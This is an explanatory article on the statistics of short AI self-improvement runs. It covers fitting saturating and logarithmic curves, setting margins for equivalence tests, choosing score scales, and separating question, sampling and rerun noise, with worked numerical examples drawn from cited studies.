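# Telling Saturation from Slow Sustained Growth in Short Self-Improvement Runs

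## What a short run leaves undecided

A self-improvement loop is an AI system that uses its own outputs to change itself, round after round. It may change the weights of a language model (the numbers that training adjusts) or the text and code around the model, such as its prompts, tools and memory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "self-improvement" for any system that helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where an evaluator defines "better". *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) has two further requirements. The loop must run without people annotating or correcting as it goes, and each round must build on the results of earlier ones.

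Many published self-improvement loops run for only a few rounds. The score tends to climb quickly, then more slowly, until the experiment ends. Even when a smooth curve fits the points well, it is usually unclear whether ten more rounds would have brought further small gains or none.

### What happens in a round

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, describe a standard loop that retrains a model. Their preliminary experiments on medical questions begin with an ordinary language model, 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, and about 8,300 more with the right answer but no reasoning. To create the starting system, they fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on the 1,000 worked examples so that it learns to write out long chains of reasoning.

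In each round of the loop, the current model writes ten solutions to each of the 8,300 questions, about 83,000 in all. A checker compares each solution's final answer with the known answer and discards the solutions that got it wrong. The researchers add the remaining solutions to the original 1,000 examples and train the original model on the combined set. They don't train the latest version because doing so repeatedly would make it overfit, or fit its own examples too closely. The newly trained model then writes the solutions for the next round.

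A round is one full pass of generating or proposing something, evaluating it, and keeping a change. Papers also call it an iteration or a generation. A run is one execution of the whole loop, from the starting system to the last round, so a run of three rounds yields four scores if you count the starting score.

An agent can improve itself without changing its model's weights. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, a coding agent built on a fixed language model edits its own source code. A benchmark scores each new version, and versions that can still edit code go into an archive that supplies parents for later rounds.

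### How long runs last, and why

When researchers retrain the weights, three to six rounds is common. Zhong and colleagues ran three, citing limited computational resources, and later extended the run to five. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran three and continued one model to six. When only prompts, skills or code change, runs reach into the tens and hundreds: 30 self-modifications in *Gödel Agent* (2024), 80 rounds in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, and 123 in a robotics loop that Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) mention in their census of such studies, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. These are examples, not a measured distribution, so "common" is only a loose description.

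Cost per round explains most of the difference. Each round of retraining requires generating tens of thousands of solutions, then running a training job and an evaluation. Zhang and colleagues say that their framework could in principle let agents retrain the underlying model, but that they left this out because it takes too much computation. Runs with fixed weights can cost very little, as with *Gödel Agent*, whose 30 self-modifications with four datasets cost about $15.

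A run can still be expensive when the model's weights are fixed. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about $22,000, or roughly $275 a round. Evaluation is expensive enough that Zhang and colleagues test each new agent on ten tasks before paying for more.

Rounds in different systems are therefore not comparable. One round of the medical loop retrains a model on everything that survived from 83,000 attempts, while one round of the Darwin Gödel Machine produces a single new agent, which may well be worse than its parent. Eighty rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine need not produce more improvement than three rounds of the medical loop, although they do provide more points for fitting a curve.

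### Three readings of a slowing curve

A hypothetical run starts at 40 points out of 100 and reaches 43.5, 45.5 and 46.9 in its first three rounds, gaining 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points. There are three ways to read these gains.

**Approach to a ceiling.** The loop is using up something finite, such as questions the model can almost solve. The score approaches an asymptote, a level it never passes, and further rounds soon add too little to be worth running.

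Shrinking gains do not imply that the total has a limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually exceeds any number, even though its terms shrink towards zero. A self-improvement loop could behave the same way, with each round adding less than the last but the total still rising for as long as the run continues.

The loop may have made all its gains in the first round or two. Later differences in score are then due to chance in which questions were on the test, how the model answered them, and how each training job turned out. If the researchers plot the best score so far, chance alone will produce a curve that rises and flattens, because that score can never fall.

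Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similarly shrinking gains. Zhong and colleagues took the pattern over five rounds as a sign of an upper bound, while Kwan and colleagues took it over six rounds as evidence of sustainable improvement.

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses loops that generate solutions, filter them and train the model on those that pass. A better model gets more solutions past the filter, so it has more data to learn from in the next round. In their analysis, this feedback both supports sustained improvement and explains why it eventually saturates. The theory does not determine where between improvement and saturation a given three-round run has stopped.

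*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) points out that a plateau in scores may reflect an exhausted capability or merely an uninformative way of observing it. In the second case, the system could still be improving while its scores stay flat.

### The curves

Each of the first two readings corresponds to a family of formulas. Every formula has parameters, which are numbers that a fitting procedure adjusts to bring the curve as close to the data as possible. Below, t is the number of rounds completed, C is the compute spent, S and R are scores, and ln is the natural logarithm.

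| Curve | Formula | Parameters in words | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | S = S0 + b ln(1 + t) | S0: starting score; b: speed of growth | None |
| Saturating exponential | S = S0 + A(1 − exp(−kt)) | A: total gain available; k: how fast the loop uses it up | S0 + A |
| Hyperbola | S = S0 + At/(t + h) | A: total gain available; h: rounds needed for half of it | S0 + A |
| Rising power law | S = S0 + a t^p, with p between 0 and 1 | a: gain in the first round; p: how slowly growth fades | None |
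| Power law towards a limit | R = A − D/C^B | A: the ceiling itself; D: size of the shortfall; B: how fast it shrinks | A |
| Log-sigmoid | R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B) | R0: starting score; A: the ceiling itself; Cmid: compute at which half the gain has arrived; B: steepness | A |

The letter A stands for a gain above the start in the exponential and the hyperbola, but for the ceiling itself in the last two rows. A reader cannot tell from the term "power law" alone whether a curve has a ceiling. The form that *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) discusses, A − D/C^B, has one.

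The exponential and the hyperbola both level off at a ceiling. The exponential closes the same fraction of the remaining distance each round, while the hyperbola closes a shrinking fraction, so its last few points take a very long time. The logarithmic curve gains a fixed amount, b ln 2, each time 1 + t doubles. After the first few rounds, this is nearly the same as a fixed gain each time the number of rounds doubles.

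With compute on a logarithmic axis, the log-sigmoid looks like a stretched S that starts flat, steepens, then flattens again. It is closely related to two other curves in the table. If B equals 1 and every round uses the same amount of compute, it is exactly the hyperbola. When compute is far above Cmid, it turns into the power law towards a limit, as *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* notes.

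A log-sigmoid curve is hardest to distinguish from logarithmic growth around its midpoint, Cmid, where it is almost a straight line against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both the log-sigmoid and the straight line as local approximations within a single model of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward on sampled answers. So a bounded process can look unbounded in a short enough run, even if nobody has made a mistake.

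Fitting three of these curves to the invented run gives b = 5 for the logarithmic curve, A = 13.9 and h = 3 for the hyperbola, and A = 9.1 and k = 0.48 for the exponential.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 6 | Round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 40.0 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 46.9 | 49.7 | 57.2 |
| Hyperbola | 40.0 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 46.9 | 49.2 | 52.6 |
| Saturating exponential | 40.0 | 43.5 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 49.1 |

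Through round 3 the curves never differ by more than about a tenth of a point. By round 6 they have spread over roughly one point, and by round 30 over eight.

The logarithmic curve cannot hold forever, because scores cannot exceed 100, but with these numbers it reaches 100 only after about 160,000 rounds. The limit therefore does not help anyone choose between the curves over a feasible number of rounds.

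### Why a good fit settles so little

A test score is an average over a limited number of questions, so a different set of equally fair questions would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score of 46.9% on 500 independent questions, each marked right or wrong, it is about 2.2 points, which is more than the gain in round 3. Reducing it to a tenth of a point would take around 250,000 questions. A test of ordinary size therefore can't rule out noise or show which of the three curves is correct.

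A standard error may cover repeated scoring of a single finished system, or it may cover reruns, meaning independent repeats of the whole run from the same start. Only the second kind includes random variation between runs. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this more demanding kind, reporting the average gain and its standard error over 30 seeds, each a separate setting of the random choices in the loop.

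Goodness of fit measures how close a curve comes to the data, usually as the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the points. A close fit is not necessarily evidence for the curve, because a formula with as many parameters as there are points can often pass through all of them even if it is wrong. A three-round run has four scores and the saturating exponential has three parameters, which leaves one score to test the formula. The log-sigmoid has four parameters, which leaves none unless the researchers fix the starting score beforehand.

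More data does not always settle which curve a run follows. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tracks how agents improve with time spent in an environment, compares several S-shaped curves, finds that they fit almost equally well, and concludes that the choice "cannot rest on fit". *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* treats about 75 evaluation points from a reinforcement learning run as limited data for curve fitting. Its power-law fits recovered the right asymptote only when they were restricted to the high-compute part of training, for instance from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU hours. A self-improvement run with four to seven scores provides far less data than either study had.

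### What hangs on the answer

In the invented run, 27 more rounds after the third would add 10 points if the score follows the logarithmic curve, between 5 and 6 if it follows the hyperbola, and 2 if it follows the exponential. Those rounds would cost only $15 in total, so the choice of curve matters little to the budget. When every round requires a training job, that choice determines whether more rounds are worth paying for. Some projects build this decision into the procedure. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a loop that trains software agents and stops when the score on a separate development set plateaus. A false plateau there would end the run early, and a false gain would lead to spending on rounds that do nothing.

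Telling saturation from slow growth also matters for what people can claim about self-improvement in general. Yang and colleagues tie the idea to "sustained, autonomous growth", and Zhang and colleagues write of a path towards "endless innovation". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) asserts the opposite, that current self-improvement "consistently saturates", partly because gains from refining text level off within a few iterations. Both sides are extrapolating from finite runs, and the short ones cannot support either claim.

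Establishing a logarithmic curve would refute the view that these loops always saturate, but it wouldn't fully support the optimists either. With b = 5, each further gain of 3.5 points takes about as many rounds as all the rounds before it, and ten such gains take about a thousand times as many rounds as the run so far.

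## Stating the claim and choosing the scale

The claims "the loop has plateaued" and "the loop keeps improving" are nearly impossible to refute as stated, because their defenders can dismiss a small gain or a flat round as noise. To make either claim testable, a researcher has to specify a quantity to measure, a horizon in rounds or compute, and the smallest gain over that horizon that would matter (the margin).

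Suppose the invented run from the previous section, which scored 40, 43.5, 45.5 and 46.9, continues to round 15, and someone claims that it had plateaued by round 7. A testable version of this claim is that the score on held-out questions (those not used to choose which changes to keep) rises by less than 2 points between rounds 7 and 15. The rival claim is that it rises by at least 2. The run would gain 3.5 points over those eight rounds on the logarithmic curve, 1.9 on the hyperbola and 0.3 on the exponential.

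By this standard, a run that follows the hyperbola has saturated, even though it is still rising slowly. A run can disprove a claim about eight rounds, but it cannot show whether a curve has an asymptote, because that depends on infinitely many rounds.

A margin means little without the number of rounds it covers. On the same logarithmic curve, round 31 adds only 0.16 points, but rounds 31 to 61 together add 3.5. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) similarly cautions that its statistical bounds rule out large effects at the revision depth tested, but not small effects that build up over repeated generations.

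### Choosing the margin

The margin depends on what a gain is worth. For a loop that retrains a model, it might be the smallest improvement that would justify paying for the extra training jobs. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models with similar scores were equivalent, because the gap between that group and another group of models was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the margin.

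When there is no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. In a short run, that margin can be so wide that steady growth passes for a plateau. With 500 questions, a tenth of which change between right and wrong from one version to the other, the margin is about 3.5 points, which is all the logarithmic curve would add between rounds 7 and 15.

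People seldom state a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

### Why "no significant gain" is not a plateau

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true gain were zero. When the data would not be surprising, the gain may be negligible, or the test may be too small to detect it. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes confusing these two cases as one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. The error is especially tempting at the end of a self-improvement run, when the same test set has to detect the smallest gains.

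The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the change is at least as large as the margin, rather than that there is no change. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one against a gain of 2 points or more and the other against a loss of 2 points or more. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the change is small enough to ignore. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely between −2 and +2.

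Suppose the invented run gains 0.6 points between rounds 7 and 15 on 500 questions, and 10% of the answers change between right and wrong. Because both versions answered the same questions, only the changed answers contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error is roughly the square root of 0.10/500, or 1.4 points, and the 90% interval runs from −1.7 to 2.9. The gain is not significant, but we also can't reject a gain of 2 points or more (p = 0.16). With 4,000 questions and the same observed gain, the standard error would be 0.5 points, the interval would run from −0.2 to 1.4, and we could reject a gain of 2 points or more (p = 0.003).

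Lakens distinguishes four outcomes from running both kinds of test. Here they are for the 2-point margin:

| Observed gain | Questions | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within the margin? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4,000 | −0.2 to 1.4 | No | Yes | Plateau |
| 1.1 | 4,000 | 0.3 to 1.9 | Yes | Yes | Real gain, too small to matter |
| 3.5 | 4,000 | 2.7 to 4.3 | Yes | No | Growth |
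| 0.6 | 500 | −1.7 to 2.9 | No | No | Undecided |

An interval shows growth of at least 2 points only if all of it lies above 2, as in the third row; excluding zero is not enough.

The claim that the score rises by less than 2 points needs only the test against the upper margin. But a loop whose score fell by 10 points would also pass that test, so the claim that the score has levelled off needs the test against the lower margin as well.

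Singh calculates the number of questions needed as n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m², where d is the share of questions whose result changes and m is the margin as a fraction. With d = 0.10 and m = 0.02, about 1,550 questions give an 80% chance of rejecting a 2-point gain when the true gain is zero. Lakens's stricter formula, which gives an 80% chance of passing both tests, requires about 2,140. Halving the margin quadruples the number. A true gain of 1 point also quadruples it, because the test must then distinguish 1 from 2 instead of 0 from 2, so slow growth just under the margin requires the most questions.

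Researchers who did not set a margin in advance can still report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the 4,000-question example, that margin is 1.4 points. Readers can compare it with their own margin, though *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* points out that a bound taken from the data only excludes larger effects and does not establish equivalence.

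These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A claim about the loop in general, rather than one run of it, also has to account for variation between reruns.

### Accuracy has to flatten

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an accuracy curve that keeps rising must eventually slow down, whatever is happening to the system. For example, a loop that scores 88%, 94% and 97% in successive rounds gains 6 points and then 3, even though its error rate halves each time.

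| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% | 97% |
| Errors per 100 questions | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Log-odds | 1.99 | 2.75 | 3.48 |
| Steps in a row with a 50% chance of no error | 5.4 | 11.2 | 22.8 |

In points, the gain halves from 6 to 3, as it would on a saturating exponential with a ceiling at 100. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, ln(p/(1 − p)), the gains are 0.76 and 0.72, so the scores rise in almost a straight line. If each score is the chance of getting one step of a longer task right, as in the last row, the length of task that the system can finish half the time doubles every round. So the same three scores show saturation, steady growth or exponential growth, depending on the vertical axis.

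*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose computing power grows at different rates. It proves that the gap between them eventually closes on any metric with an upper bound, and shows that many bounded metrics have closely related unbounded ones. In its example, one software engineer checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often, which can't exceed 100% of the time. Another wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible at a tolerable error rate, and that length of time has no upper bound. The right scale depends on which of these improvements someone would pay for, and researchers should choose it before seeing the curve.

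**Log-odds** are the easiest option because they need no new data. This scale treats equal multiplications of the odds as equal progress. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) note in *Propensity Inference* that moving from 33% to 50% and moving from 96% to 98% both roughly double the odds.

Log-odds also assume that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 100, and either assumption can be wrong. On questions with four options, guessing alone gets 25%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a model that includes the guessing rate. With that correction, a rise from 30% to 40% is a gain of 1.25 on the log-odds scale instead of 0.44. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted ceilings of 94% and 92% to the benchmarks MMLU and GPQA Diamond. If the true ceiling in the example above were 98%, replacing 100 with 98 in the formula would change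 the gains from 0.76 and 0.72 to 0.98 and 1.42, and the loop would seem to be speeding up. But fitted ceilings aren't reliable enough to show whether it is, because the same paper's fit for HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has a ceiling of 104%.

Log-odds also become noisier near the top. On 500 questions the standard error is about 0.14 at 88% and 0.26 at 97%, where only 15 wrong answers remain. This larger error is useful because raw scores near a limit can look more precise than they are. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) simulated two groups with a fixed underlying difference and moved both towards the end of the scale. For some kinds of data, the raw difference shrank towards zero and its confidence interval narrowed, so the equivalence test wrongly found the groups equivalent. A log transformation prevented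 this for one of these kinds of data but not for others, such as ratings on a short scale.

**Harder questions.** A researcher can replace the test with one that the system still mostly fails. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the top models score near the benchmark's ceiling and too close together to tell apart. Saturation in this sense is a property of the test, not of the loop. Switching tests assumes that the harder questions measure the same ability. The old and new scores also can't be plotted as one curve unless the researcher rescores the earlier versions of the system on the new test.

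**Task length.** *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to a system's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

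*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) explains why this measure can grow quickly while accuracy flattens. If each step has the same independent chance e of failing, a system has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps without an error, or roughly 0.69/e. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length. This formula gives the last row of the table above. It does not hold if the system can notice and repair its mistakes, or if one mistake makes others more likely.

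METR's method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A loop whose ability grew steadily would move quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down.

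Even a scale with no upper limit needs tasks that the system fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do.

**Elo ratings.** When versions of a system can compete, Elo ratings can summarise who beats whom. A difference in Elo is proportional to the log-odds of winning, so it can keep growing after the win rate has flattened near 100%. Elo assumes that strength is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. A loop that trains each version only to beat the previous one can break this assumption. If every version beats its predecessor 60% of the time, adding up the differences gives a gain of about 70 Elo points per round, even if later versions are no stronger overall than earlier ones.

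Rating saved versions against fixed opponents reduces the problem. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains simulated badminton players against copies of themselves, does this but still does not rely on small differences between neighbouring versions. The ratings are also only relative. For the board game Hex, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) solved this by setting the rating of perfect play to zero, which gives the scale a real ceiling.

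### Rounds, proposals, tokens or compute

The choice of horizontal axis can also affect whether a curve appears to saturate. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) lets agents retry failed tasks. The share of tasks solved was about 62% after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five, which the paper describes as saturating. A constant gain of 8 points per doubling of attempts would have given 75% after three and 81% after five. The shortfall of about 2 points at five attempts is weak evidence for a ceiling. These retries are not a self-improvement loop, but the same problem applies to one, since a curve that looks nearly flat per attempt can be close to steady growth per doubling.

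Rounds are a sensible unit for studying how a loop works if each round does about the same amount of work. If the number of candidate changes tested varies from round to round, the number of candidates is a better unit. The axis should be total compute when the goal is to decide whether to pay for a longer run, or total tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) if the system is billed by the token. Either total should include evaluation and the changes that the loop rejected.

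Suppose each round uses twice as much compute as the one before, perhaps because each improvement takes more attempts to find. A steady gain of 1 point per round is then a straight line when plotted against rounds, but it is only about 1 point per doubling of compute, which is logarithmic growth.

Later rounds can also use fewer tokens. In *SEA-Eval*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had agents with a lasting memory repeat the same easy tasks. One of them, GenericAgent, used an average of about 199,000 tokens the first time, 79,000 the second and 64,000 the third, so all three rounds together used only 1.7 times as many tokens as the first. Its success rate on these tasks was already 95%, which left little room to rise, and the main improvement was the drop in token use. When the details of the task changed, token use rose to 96,000 and then 140,000, so some of the reduction was specific to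 the repeated task.

If each round uses at least some minimum amount of compute, switching the horizontal axis from rounds to compute can stretch or squeeze a curve but can't add or remove a ceiling. Changing the vertical axis can add or remove one.

### Gain per doubling

The gain per doubling is a convenient way to combine the horizon and the margin. It is the score at twice the current rounds or compute minus the current score, or G(x) = S(2x) − S(x), where x is the quantity on the horizontal axis and S(x) is the score at x.

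When counting rounds, it helps to count the starting system as 1, so that x = 1 + t after t rounds. The doublings then end at rounds 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The logarithmic curve becomes S = S0 + b ln x, and

G = b ln(2x) − b ln x = b ln 2 ≈ 0.69b.

Since x has dropped out, this is the fixed gain noted in the previous section.

On the saturating exponential, a doubling takes the run from round t to round 2t + 1. Subtracting the two scores gives

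G = A(exp(−kt) − exp(−k(2t + 1))) = A exp(−kt)(1 − exp(−k(t + 1))).

The last bracket approaches 1 as t grows, while exp(−kt) shrinks towards zero and takes the gain with it. The curves fitted to the invented run give these values:

| Rounds | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 7 | 7 to 15 | 15 to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hyperbola | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
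| Saturating exponential | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The curves first separate in the third doubling, from round 3 to round 7, which begins just as a three-round run ends.

Doubling t itself means comparing round 2 with round 1 and round 6 with round 3. The gain on the logarithmic curve then starts at 0.41b and rises towards 0.69b, which could be mistaken for acceleration.

A falling gain per doubling of compute does not prove a ceiling. If the score is logarithmic in rounds and every round costs twice as much as the last, the gain per doubling shrinks towards zero even though the score has no upper limit. For someone paying for the compute, this may be practically the same as saturation, and it counts as saturation under a claim that states a horizon and margin.

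### The current version or the best so far

A researcher can plot the score of the version each round produces, or the best score up to that round. Fogelson and colleagues assume that performance never falls as compute grows, because a developer can discard a worse model and keep the earlier one. This assumption is reasonable for deciding which system to use. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* plots both, with the running maximum in bold and the individual models faded behind it.

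The current version's score is the better guide to whether the loop still works. Suppose five successive versions score 47, 44, 46, 43 and 48. The best-so-far curve is 47, 47, 47, 47 and 48, which looks like a plateau followed by a small advance, but three of the four later versions scored below the first. In the medical loop described earlier, a decline could feed into later rounds through the training data. A bad version does less damage in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can return to the earlier agents in its archive.

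An equivalence test for a plateau should use the current version's scores, because the best-so-far score doesn't show declines and can rise by chance alone.

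## Measuring each round precisely enough

A margin of 2 points is of little use if scores can move by 3 points when nothing has improved. In a self-improvement run, this movement comes from the choice of test questions, the random sampling of the system's answers and differences between reruns of the whole loop. Researchers can reduce the error from these sources with more questions, more answers per question and more reruns, respectively, so they need to know which source contributes most.

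### Questions and answers

When a system answers each of n questions once and every answer is right or wrong, the standard error of a score p is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a score is 2.2 points for 500 questions at 44% accuracy. For 30 questions at 50%, it is 9.1 points, and each question changes the score by 3.3 points.

Loops that edit an agent's code often use tests closer to the smaller size. On the Polyglot benchmark, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine must solve more than 40% of its ten trial tasks to advance to a set of 50. An agent that solves half of such tasks on average would fail to advance 38% of the time. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares three self-improving agents that scored 85.6%, 86.7% and 88.3% on 60 tasks. With one attempt per task, each score would have a standard error of over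 4 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores is less than two tasks.

The formula above lumps together the error from the choice of questions and the error from sampling answers. Wang (2025) separates them in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If q is the system's chance of solving a particular question, then

p(1 − p) = Var(q) + mean of q(1 − q).

Var(q), the spread of q across questions, comes from the choice of questions, and the mean of q(1 − q) comes from sampling answers. Averaging K answers per question divides the sampling part by K but leaves Var(q) unchanged.

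In Wang's data, q roughly follows a distribution that makes the two parts equal. Collecting ten answers to each of 500 questions, instead of one, then reduces the standard error only from 2.2 points to 1.6. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent would incorrectly give 0.7. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, avoids this mistake by grouping related answers. Questions about the same passage need similar treatment, because a system that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a correction that adds the covariance between such questions to the error. Errors of this general kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors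 40 to 60% too small.

Some researchers run the whole test several times and report the spread of the scores. Wang objects that this measures only the randomness in the model's answers, because the questions never change. The spread is also an imprecise estimate of that randomness. In a simulation with 100 questions and five repeats, an estimate made from the individual question results had about one five-hundredth the variance of one made from the total scores. This is a good reason to save the result for every question, not just the total.

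### Scoring every round on the same questions

To tell whether a loop is still improving, we need the standard error of the gain between two rounds, which depends on both scores. If two rounds score about 44% on different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the gain is 2.2 × √2, or 3.1 points. If they are scored on the same questions, it falls to about √(d/n), where d is the share of results that changed and n is the number of questions. In the previous section's example, d was 10% and the standard error was 1.4 points.

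That share is optimistic for a system that samples its answers. Wang estimates that even an unchanged system that scores 44% would give different results on about 25% of the questions if tested twice. Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error, with one answer per question, is about as large as the standard error of a single score, which makes it 2.2 points here.

| How two rounds are scored, with 500 questions | Standard error of the gain |
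|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 3.1 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 2.2 points |
| Same questions, five answers each | 1.1 points |
| Same questions, 36 answers each | 0.5 points |

The last two rows use a ratio from Wang's comparison of two training runs that began from the same model. In that comparison, the question error on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was about a sixth of the sampling error. Successive rounds of a loop may be less alike than those two runs, and extra answers would then help less. On an older coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

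In the SWE-bench comparison, the gap between the two training runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question. It rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. A loop with three rounds produces too few versions to average this way, so its researchers have to sample more answers from each one.

Using the same questions in every round also preserves the shape of the curve. An unusually easy set tends to raise every score, which moves the whole curve up but leaves most of the gains between rounds intact. Error bars around the individual scores therefore overstate the uncertainty about whether the curve is flattening, so it is better to put them around the gains.

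Comparing many pairs of rounds can also produce false positives. Six rounds and the starting system give 21 pairs, so at the 5% level we would expect about one "significant" difference even if nothing had changed. The *evalci* library adjusts for every pair, including any that a researcher might leave out of the paper.

### Why rescoring cannot replace reruns

Scoring one finished system many times, with a new evaluation seed (a setting of its random choices) each time, leaves out the variation between reruns. Suppose that reruns of a loop end with true scores that have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that sampling answers adds an error of 1 point each time someone scores a system. With R reruns, each scored m times, the standard error of the average is

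SE = √(2²/R + 1²/(R × m)),

leaving aside the error from the choice of questions. One run scored 25 times has a standard error of 2.0 points, although the scatter of the 25 scores would suggest 0.2. Five runs scored once each have a standard error of 1.0.

A longer test does not solve this either. Luck in round 1, such as which solutions happened to pass the filter, changes the training data or code that later rounds build on, so it can raise or lower the results on many questions together. Wang similarly argues that in ordinary model training, sampling errors average out because they are independent across questions, but a training seed affects the questions jointly. On one test, models that differed only in their training seed showed significant differences more often than chance would produce, and on another they showed them less often. Researchers therefore have to measure this variation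 rather than assume its size.

How much final gains vary between runs can depend on details of the loop. In the 30-seed experiment from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, the standard deviation of final gains was about 0.4 points when runs simply kept the best-scoring candidate, and about 1.4 points under a stricter rule for accepting changes. Both sets of runs used the same starting system and the same model to propose changes.

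For a claim about the loop, each rerun gives one data point, such as its gain between rounds 7 and 15. If the standard deviation between reruns is 1 point, the 90% interval for the average gain extends 4.5 points either side with two reruns, 1.7 with three and 0.95 with five. The interval for two is so wide because two runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Two reruns can reveal that a result is fragile, but they can rarely establish a plateau within a 2-point margin. On a fixed budget, each extra rerun also leaves fewer rounds per run.

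### When the development curve has the wrong shape

Even if all these errors are small, the curve can be misleading if the scores come from the questions that guide the loop. In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a loop that trains a model to interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In each round they examined the model's mistakes on 3,000 feedback questions and built new training questions aimed at its weaknesses. They then trained three candidate models on different mixtures of questions and kept the one that did best on a separate selection set. They measured the result on seven outside benchmarks.

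| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the feedback set | 39.63% | 32.77% | 26.77% | 21.33% |
| Fall in that error, in points | | 6.87 | 6.00 | 5.43 |
| Average score on seven outside benchmarks | 30.15 | 43.22 | 46.23 | 46.61 |
| Gain in that average | | 13.07 | 3.01 | 0.38 |

On the outside benchmarks, nearly 80% of the total gain came in the first round, and four of the seven scores fell in the last round. On the feedback set, the error falls in almost a straight line, and the trend is even straighter in log-odds, with gains of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.30. A forecast based only on the feedback set would therefore predict steady improvement in round 4.

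The contrast between the two curves is clear, but the case for a plateau is weaker. The outside curve comes from a single run, and Wang and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.40 points for its round 1 score, well above the final gain of 0.38. Two simpler versions of the loop did lose points in round 3, 1.80 and 1.05 respectively, but these were also single runs. On another test set, LUDB, accuracy kept rising, by 7.83, 2.00 and 3.96 points.

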